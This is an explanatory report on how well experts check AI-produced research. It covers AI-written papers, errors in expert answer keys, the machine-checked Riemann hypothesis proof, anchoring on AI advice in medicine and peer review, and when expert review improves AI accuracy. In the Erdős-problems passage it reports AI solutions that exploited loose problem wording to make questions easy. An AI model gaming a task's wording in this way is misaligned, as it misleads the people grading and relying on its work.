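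The human verdicts have the same limitation. The graders saw no good paper by an AI, so the study could not measure how often they would wrongly reject one. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have seen a different approach as a worse one. The study's leaders raise this objection and add that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

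The objection matters more for some criticisms than for others. A reviewer might unfairly call a rival approach "of limited interest." But anyone can check whether an agent picked its test cases by hand or drew a general conclusion from a few failures, and the agents' own AI reviewers had raised both problems. The rejections therefore look sound, though they would be more convincing if a third expert who had never worked on the question and did not know who wrote the paper had agreed.

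A further run makes it less likely that one model or its software caused the problems. The team gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. It found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it used its whole budget in just over two days and again ran experiments too small to answer the question.

### Mistakes in answers that experts had approved

Researchers often measure AI systems, or the people checking them, against answers vetted by experts, but these answers can be wrong. Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians to test AI systems. In 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written test, and found that about 29% of the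 answers conflicted with published research.

An error in a problem does not always make its answer wrong, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But either kind of mistake can distort a study of reviewers. If 29% of an answer key is wrong, an expert who gets every question right will score only 71%. If she correctly rejects an AI's answer that matches an error in the key, the study will record a false alarm.

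### Expert judgements of AI proofs

A proof has to meet a stricter standard than an analysis or a paper, because each step must follow from the earlier ones. Mathematicians can still disagree about whether a long proof meets that standard, and they sometimes change their minds. In First Proof, a 2026 test, mathematicians posed ten research questions they had already answered in unpublished proofs. OpenAI at first thought its model's answer to the second question was probably correct, but withdrew that judgement after outside mathematicians looked at the proof.

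A correct proof can also answer the wrong question. Of the 200 graded solutions from Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5% of the 200) also answered the question as Erdős had meant it. In the other 50, the AI had typically exploited loose wording that made the problem easy, and a grader who checked only the logic would have accepted them.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis by machine

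In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the basic axioms. Like any software, the kernel could have bugs. But according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

The largest test of this method so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture describes where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary proof. The code is far too long for anyone to read.

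One day later, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file from it.
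3. The community wrote a separate short file containing only Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem that Alpöge had proved and found that they were the same.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The community also ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute code, in case malicious content in the original files interfered with the result.

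Together, these checks make it very unlikely that an invalid step got through, so their miss rate for errors of logic, as it would be measured for a human reviewer, is close to zero. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said soon after the announcement that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. He could not have read it by then, so his confidence must have come largely from Lean. In the same news report, reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he warned that people have to be careful that Lean is proving what they want it to prove.

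The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case in that respect, because the formal statement already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit their proof. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved a classical theorem about prime numbers using the same family of functions, and that proof would probably have failed if they had defined the functions wrongly.

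Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that his formal statement matched the real problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities have since done so, on 21 November. The article also mentions a second proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced on the same day. It depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and outsiders cannot finish checking the proof without it.

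The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since become much shorter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions on 25 November, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking tools on the shorter version and found no errors, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results. Alpöge's claim that a written proof would take more than 250,000 pages had no bearing on the code, and he admitted on 23 November that it was a joke.

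In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president said the rules dated from before AI and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. Specialists in Lean, however, regard the proof as verified.

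### What people still have to check

Lean established that the theorem is true, but Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge wrote in his note that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his own summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Rubinstein is writing an explanation with the help of several AI systems, but his 265-page draft still lacks readable proofs of some intermediate results.

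Bastounis and colleagues argue that written proofs which an AI has translated into Lean should go through the same peer review as other proofs, because the Lean version may take a different route. The difference doesn't matter to a reviewer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but one who wants to use a lemma from the written proof in her own work needs to know whether that lemma is correct, and Lean may never have checked it.

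In its statement of 21 November, the community certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version, which covers a broader family of functions. Anyone who wants to rely on that version needs to make the same comparison between the formal statement and the intended one.

That comparison is harder when no trusted statement exists in advance. Eigner and colleagues list several ways it can go wrong. If a translation turns "odd" into "prime", Lean will still accept the statement as well formed. Lean also fills some gaps with default values, such as 0 for the lower bound of an empty set, so a quantity that does not exist can appear well defined. They also describe a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and left most of the checking of meaning to other AI systems, and many of the resulting statements were wrong.

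Better software will reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text, so somebody will sometimes have to decide what the author meant. This is much faster than checking a proof, since a theorem may fill only a few lines while its proof fills thousands. Alignment researchers are in a worse position, because nobody has a formal statement of "this training method makes the model less deceptive" to give to Lean.

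Most AI-written mathematics has received far less attention than the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts by an unreleased model. Early reports put the number at 722, while Eigner and colleagues count 719, in 372 groups of related papers. OpenAI lists Lean versions for about 42% of the main results in its repository and warns that some of the others "could have issues". A reviewer can begin checking a result that has a Lean version by comparing the formal statement with the written one, but has to read the proof for the remaining 58%.

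## Anchoring: how seeing the AI's answer changes the expert's judgement

The scientists who checked Kosmos's conclusions worked without its code and citations, but they had read the conclusions first, which can be enough to change how they check. A scientist who knows that the AI found a correlation of 0.7 may stop looking for mistakes once her own analysis gives about 0.7, but recheck her work if it gives 0.2.

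The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974, when they found that people's estimates shifted towards a number they had just seen, even if it was irrelevant. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust and widely replicated findings about human decisions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes experiments by Englich and colleagues in which even experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one experiment the participants got the number by rolling dice themselves, so they had no reason to treat it as advice.

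### Anchoring, automation bias and learning

An AI's answer usually contains more information than a dice roll, so an expert who moves towards it may be doing the right thing. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a training method will make a model less deceptive, then reads that the AI puts the chance at 60%, and settles on 40%. She could reach the same 40% because the AI's answer drew on experiments she had not heard about, or because seeing the 60% figure raised her estimate even though she found nothing new in the AI's reasons.

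Experimenters can separate anchoring from reasonable learning by controlling the advice. If the number comes from dice, all movement towards it is anchoring, because it carries no information. Deliberately wrong advice is a less pure test, since an expert who doesn't know it is wrong may have good reason to trust the system. But moving towards wrong advice makes the expert's judgement worse in either case, and experimenters can measure by how much.

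Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It overlaps with anchoring, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one form of automation bias. A reviewer who signs off on a wrong estimate of 60% shows automation bias. If she instead lowers it to 40% when the evidence alone would have led her to 20%, she has rejected the output but is still anchored on it. She also shows automation bias if she overlooks a bug because an automatic code check raised no warning, but in that case there is no number to anchor on.

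### How far an expert should move

The weight of advice measures the movement:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

For the reviewer above, the weight is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moved away from the advice, and undefined if she agreed with the AI from the start, because the denominator is then 0.

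*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on how far people move their judgements towards advice. They usually move about 30% of the way. The average was about 45% in one set of experiments with advice from algorithms, and about 54% among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help.

Whether 0.54 is too much depends on how accurate the doctors and the AI were. Suppose that neither the expert nor the AI tends to err in one direction, and that their errors are independent. If the expert gives the AI's answer a weight of $w$, the variance of her final error is

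$$(1-w)^2 \sigma_H^2 + w^2 \sigma_A^2$$

where $\sigma_H^2$ is the variance of her own errors and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of the AI's. This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

If the expert and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. The less accurate the expert is compared with the AI, the further she should move toward its answer. The table shows two invented cases, using the standard deviation as the typical size of an error, in percentage points.

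| Weight on the AI's answer | Final error if the expert's is 15 and the AI's is 10 | Final error if the expert's is 10 and the AI's is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| 1 (copies it) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Best weight | 8.3 (at 0.69) | 8.9 (at 0.20) |

When the AI is more accurate than the expert, an expert who moves the usual 30% of the way toward its answer does worse than if she had copied it. Moving halfway is worse than ignoring the AI when the AI is much less accurate. We can't say whether a weight of advice is too high or too low without measuring both error rates, and hardly anyone has done that for forecasts about untested research. The assumption that the two sets of errors are independent is also doubtful, because an expert and an AI that have learned from the same papers will share some mistakes, and averaging their answers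 does not remove those.

### What disappears from the record

A reviewer who adjusts her estimate toward the AI's by the right amount gives a better final estimate, but it is no longer an independent check on the AI. She and the AI initially disagreed by 40 points, but if she records only her final estimate, the recorded disagreement is 20. If her laboratory reviews a claim again only when reviewer and AI differ by more than 30 points, it will not review this one again.

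The next person to use the reviewer's estimate can also count the AI twice. A manager who averages the AI's 60% with the reviewer's 40% gets 50%, and may believe that the two had equal weight. But the reviewer had already moved halfway from her first estimate of 20% to the AI's 60%, so the AI's real weight in the average is 75%.

Adding more reviewers makes anchoring harder to see. Suppose three reviewers would have answered 10%, 20% and 30% on their own, but each sees the AI's answer of 60% and moves halfway towards it. They report 35%, 40% and 45%. Their average has doubled from 20% to 40%, and the range of their answers has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so they seem to agree closely even though none of them has heard from the others. A larger panel would average out the reviewers' individual mistakes, but half of any mistake by the AI would remain however many people took part.

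The reviewer can avoid this loss by writing down both her first and final estimates. The first shows whether she independently agreed, though the final one may well be better to act on.

### Pathologists with and without an AI

Rosbach and colleagues measured these effects in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years of experience. Participants looked at images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%.

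In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same 20 two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector with no planted errors. It did very well on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest. The screen also marked the cells the AI had detected and showed example images to explain the AI's estimates.

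| Result | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Estimated weight on the AI's answer | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but it did less well on the practical question of whether a sample was above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments, a participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and overturned 38 correct judgements.

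The 38 overturned judgements are about 7% of the 560 assessments, within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine. But bad advice could overturn a correct judgement only when the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right. Many of the assessments did not meet both conditions, so the rate among those that did must have been higher than 7%.

Across all 560 assessments, the estimated weights were 0.44 for the AI's answer and 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate. The weight on the AI's answer was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. It seems the experts could often tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to disregard the bad.

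The design makes that reading less certain, because nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. People who repeat an estimate after two weeks will give a somewhat different number even without seeing an AI's answer. If their first estimate was far off, their second will tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to any accurate AI estimate. Some of the 0.74 and some of the 67 changes of side would therefore probably have appeared without the AI. The 0.30 is better evidence of a harmful pull, because fully adopting those answers meant ending up further from the truth.

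Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant increase. It did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. Rosbach and colleagues say that when experts did abandon a correct judgement, their new answers were further from the truth under the countdown. But there were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without, and they varied widely, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also an odd way to simulate a pathologist's normal time pressure, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

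Each step up through four bands of professional experience reduced reliance by 0.06. The total difference between people with under five years and people with over fifteen was about 0.18, although only two participants were in the lowest band. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, also found that more training gave strong protection, but its sample was also small.

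Participants who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence also rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when participants had the AI's help. Relying on the AI may have made them more confident, since it is reassuring to see a machine agree with you. Either way, a reviewer's confidence after reading the AI's answer does not show that she reached her judgement independently.

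### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is closer to checking arguments in prose than cell counts are, because the advice came from a language model. The experimenters also randomised who received the errors. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

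Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence range 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. Looking at the AI's answer was optional, and about 70% of the participating physicians chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

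The comparison group, however, had correct advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors. A third group with no AI would have separated the two. Other experiments suggest that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below unaided accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of the advice.

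The largest drops in accuracy come from an earlier study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A researcher who has used an AI system for months and found it mostly right is in a similar position to those radiologists after the first ten images.

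Studies closer to ordinary practice are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some specialists received an AI's assessment before the consultation. A classifier could hardly tell their clinical notes from those of other specialists, which suggests that they were not copying the assessment. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who oversaw a medical language model called AMIE usually caught its hallucinations. Many were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses, but this figure would leave out any that they failed to notice.

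These results don't contradict the trials with planted errors. The trial in Pakistan put serious mistakes in half of its cases and the mammogram study gave wrong suggestions for 12 of its 50 images, while the two studies of practice used whatever the model produced. Planted errors can be used to measure how often doctors are misled when the AI is badly wrong, but not how often the AI is badly wrong in practice. The absence of a general shift in clinical notes doesn't rule out a few patients for whom the AI was badly wrong.

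### What climate scientists noticed about themselves

One way to study anchoring is to ask experts whether the AI influenced them. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* with 13 climate scientists who had used Google's Gemini to write a report on a contested question, the stability of the system of Atlantic currents known as AMOC. Gemini wrote the outline and first draft, and the scientists revised both. Afterwards, four of the scientists agreed that anchoring on the draft was a concern, three disagreed and six were neutral.

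Buck and colleagues correctly conclude that a majority did not report concern, but only three of the 13 explicitly denied the problem. It is also hard for people to judge how much a draft has influenced them. A scientist would need to know what she would have written without it, and none of them had written that down.

The final report kept the ideas in 123 of the AI draft's 131 sentences (94%) and in 81 of the 82 sentences of the draft's outline. That could mean that the scientists were anchored, or that the draft was mostly right. About 58% of the final report's sentences had no counterpart in the draft, which Buck and colleagues take as a sign that the draft had not limited the scientists. I would not put much weight on that, since a group can add many sentences to an outline without asking whether it covers the right subjects.

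The two most important corrections are better evidence that the scientists kept their own judgement. They contradicted the draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening. They also lowered the confidence level from "medium" to "low" for the claim that human activity had caused the weakening. So experts can overrule an AI on a question that no experiment will settle soon. We don't know whether they would have chosen "low" without first seeing "medium", because no second group wrote the report from scratch.

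### From diagnoses to research claims

The direction of the effect probably carries over from medicine to research, but the sizes do not. Anchoring is not specific to medicine, and a researcher who forecasts an experiment's result is estimating an uncertain number, much as the pathologists were. The 7% and 14-point figures depend on how accurate those experts and AI systems were, and on which errors the experimenters planted.

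Anchoring may be stronger for research claims than for medical diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, and a claim about an untried training method is harder to corroborate than a diagnosis that a doctor has made many times. However, a researcher usually has more than ten seconds to judge a claim and can sometimes run an experiment, which may weaken the anchoring. A clear result from her own test gives her evidence to weigh against the AI's number, if she still decides to run the test after reading a convincing answer.

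Scientific peer review is the closest thing to a direct test. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to one of two policies. The first banned language models, and the second let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper's quality or find its weaknesses. Average scores under the two policies were 3.31 and 3.32, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviewers' confidence also hardly differed.

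This is good evidence that permission to use an AI as a reading aid does not shift scores. It provides little evidence about anchoring on an AI's verdict, because the second policy prohibited asking for one. Many reviewers also ignored the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues compared the policies, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether asking an AI for its opinion changed reviewers' scores.

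An older analysis of another machine-learning conference, ICLR, did find a difference. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. An AI's favourable opinion may have raised those reviewers' scores. But the reviewers chose to use AI, and reviewers who make that choice may already be more generous or more hurried. A third conference, AAAI, produced AI reviews of papers submitted to its 2026 meeting and surveyed its community about them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found from 5,834 responses that people considered the reviews helpful, but this does not show how far such reviews move human scores.

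None of these studies gave reviewers a wrong AI verdict on a research claim and measured the effect. Researchers could do this with claims already known to be true or false. They would show some reviewers a correct AI answer, some a wrong one and some none, then compare the groups' miss rates and false alarm rates. The group shown no AI answer is essential, for the same reason that the trial in Pakistan needed such a group.

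Such an experiment should also let reviewers answer "I don't know", which is often the right response to a forecast about untested research. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could consult an AI almost stopped giving that answer. In two of its studies, participants without access to AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. In a later study, participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, but this did not significantly increase how often they declined. A reviewer who would have reported that the evidence was insufficient may therefore give a verdict after seeing an AI's answer.

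### Reducing the pull

The simplest precaution is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's, so that anyone can later see how large the original disagreement was. This does not stop her from moving towards the AI's answer. The general practitioners whose weight of advice averaged 0.54 had already given a first estimate, since the measure can't be calculated without one, and they still moved more than halfway towards the advice on average.

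A reviewer who judges first can still benefit from the AI's help. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The main drawback of judging first is effort, since the reviewer has to form a view of every claim, including those she would otherwise have accepted with little scrutiny. She may also become attached to her first answer. In the first invented case above, where the AI was more accurate than the reviewer, someone who moved only 30% of the way towards the AI's answer had a typical error of 10.9 points when 8.3 was possible.

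The expert's first judgement also has to stay hidden from the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that what a doctor tells a model can push its advice toward accurate or harmful recommendations. Eight of the 13 climate scientists noticed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If a reviewer types "I think this is about 20%" and then asks for a second opinion, an answer of 25% does little to confirm the estimate.

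Hiding the AI's conclusion goes further. Someone turns the claim into a question, so that "this method halves the rate of deception" becomes "what will this method do to the rate of deception?", and the reviewer answers from the evidence. This works for a number or a choice between two options, but less well for a long argument, because the reviewer can't check the steps without reading them, and hiding them means asking her to redo the research. The AI's answer also has to be unavailable, even on request. In the experiments on "I don't know", just having the option of consulting an AI changed how people answered, so a button marked "show the AI's view" may undo much of the benefit.

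Showing reviewers how confident the AI is may sometimes help. A confident tone can mislead them, but an accurate warning about a particular answer is useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning on 72 physicians, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

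The physicians received both pieces of information together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light, which is itself additional AI advice, helps when the other models recognise the error. But if they all make the same mistake, the reviewer sees a green light next to a wrong answer and has another reason to accept it.

A laboratory could instead require each reviewer to write down a reason why the AI might be wrong before she accepts its claim. This could plausibly help, because it prompts her to look for evidence she would otherwise have little reason to seek. But it has the least support of the remedies discussed here. The studies of explanations tested reasons that a machine gave for its own answer, and Rosbach and colleagues leave interventions that force people to think before accepting advice to future work. The requirement could also become a formality. A reviewer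 with forty claims to check can write the same objection for each, such as "the sample may be too small", and if she starts to believe it, she will reject correct claims along with the wrong ones.

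## Whether an expert's review improves on the AI's own answer

An expert who reviews an AI's answer may correct a mistake, but she may also make the answer worse by changing something that was right. The more accurate the AI is, the more opportunities she has to introduce errors this way.

### Two correction rates

Two rates determine what her review does to accuracy. One, $f$, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that she turns into right ones. The other, $s$, is the share of its right answers that she turns into wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability $p$, her review changes the share of correct answers by

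$$(1 - p)f - ps$$

where $(1-p)f$ is the gain from the answers she fixes and $ps$ is the loss from those she spoils. For a yes-or-no claim, $f$ is 1 minus her miss rate and $s$ is her false alarm rate. For a longer answer, $f$ will usually be lower than that, because she can notice a mistake and replace it with another one.

Suppose a reviewer fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. (These rates are invented.)

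| AI's accuracy | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Change in points | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0% | 2.5% | +12.5 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 6.0% | 4.0% | +2.0 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 4.5% | −1.5 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 4.75% | −3.25 | 91.75% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but her review lowers accuracy once the AI's own accuracy passes $f/(f+s)$, about 86% for her. A laboratory that found her review helpful with last year's model, which was right 80% of the time, could therefore keep using her with a new model that is right 95% of the time and lose about three points of accuracy without noticing. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

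In practice, the rates would change with the model too. A better model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so $f$ will probably fall. If $f$ fell to 10% in the last row, the loss would grow to 4.25 points. But $s$ may also fall, because a reviewer who trusts the model changes fewer answers. In the extreme case, she changes nothing and accuracy stays the same.

Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight. If acting on a wrong claim does ten times as much damage as discarding a correct one, the reviewer in the last row is still worth having, since 1.5 × 10 is more than 4.75.

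Studies rarely report both rates, but *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) gives enough data to calculate them for one AI reviewer. A small model had sorted 441 samples from a messaging service into three categories, one of them for prohibited content, and had labelled 219 correctly (49.7%). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then classified the same samples without seeing those labels. It correctly labelled 48 of the 222 samples that the small model had got wrong ($f$ ≈ 22%) and mislabelled 52 of the 219 that the small model had got right ($s$ ≈ 24%). Replacing the small model's labels with GPT-4.1's would have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

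### Flagging an answer instead of changing it

A reviewer does less damage if she flags doubtful answers for another check instead of changing them. Suppose the AI gives 10,000 answers, 95% of them correct, and the reviewer above doubts 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. She then doubts 150 wrong answers and 475 right ones. If she overwrites all 625, fixing the wrong ones and spoiling the right ones, 9,175 answers end up correct. If she only flags them, 9,500 are still correct and somebody has to recheck 625.

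The flagged batch is much better suited to review than the original one, because only 76% of the AI's answers in it are right. A colleague with the same two rates as the reviewer, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, would correct 45 of the wrong answers and change about 24 right answers to wrong ones. An experiment that settled every flagged case would correct all 150 errors without introducing any.

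Flagging also requires less of the reviewer, who can write "this citation doesn't support the claim" without knowing which citation would. But it creates extra work, and because three quarters of her flags are false alarms, her colleagues may start to ignore them.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which people critique AI-written video captions and the model revises them. A critique has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. Reviewers don't have to rewrite the captions themselves, but a mistaken critique can still spoil a correct caption, just as a reviewer's own rewrite can.

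### Doctors who edited AI answers

In OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, physicians had the chance to edit answers from two generations of models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, they could improve the answers of models from September 2024. Responses that physicians wrote without AI scored lowest.

By April 2025, the unedited answers of o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the physicians' responses. The Decoder does not report how editing affected these newer answers. Physicians could still have improved them, since a doctor can spot a dangerous dose even in an answer better than her own would have been. But she had less to fix, as o3 scored 0.60 on the full benchmark, against 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024.

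HealthBench scores add up points for many separate features of an answer, so they are not quite the $p$ in the formula. Completeness is one of those features, so a doctor who shortens an answer for a worried patient may lose points even if the patient would understand the shorter version better. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, including its own, though it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

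Doctors tend to shorten AI drafts when they edit them. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions by writing the answer themselves, editing an AI's draft, or telling the AI what to change. In the editing condition, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and made 39 deletions and 14 additions. The answers they wrote themselves received 14 harmful ratings, compared with 7 in the editing condition and 5 when they gave the AI instructions.

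These numbers are too small to rank the three methods with any confidence. The study also had no group in which every AI draft was left unedited, so it is unclear whether the doctors made the drafts safer or the drafts were already safer than the doctors' own answers. The 110 unedited drafts are also hard to interpret, because a doctor can leave a draft alone either because it is good or because she hasn't read it carefully.

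### What hundreds of experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as the formula would predict.

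Most of those systems predated chatbots, so the result might have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI using almost entirely new studies. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
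| Human with AI, against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The estimate of −0.35 is based on much less evidence, 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters didn't test the AI by itself. The estimate shrinks to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues leave out experiments with unusual results.

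Comparison with "the better of the two" is a little too strict a test of the combination, because in a small experiment the higher of the two scores is probably partly luck. The experiments also differ greatly. Some measured speed or creative quality, and in many of them people used AI to do a task rather than checking a finished answer. A laboratory therefore can't use the averages to predict how its own reviewers would do.

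To find out whether expert review improves accuracy, a laboratory has to compare the AI's reviewed answers with its unreviewed ones. Experts may judge claims better with the AI's help than without it and still be less accurate than the AI alone, in which case their review makes the answers worse.

AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, so it also needs checking. A second AI from a different company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. The human audits were also small, and Vaccaro and colleagues call them a sanity check.

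### Finding errors in published studies

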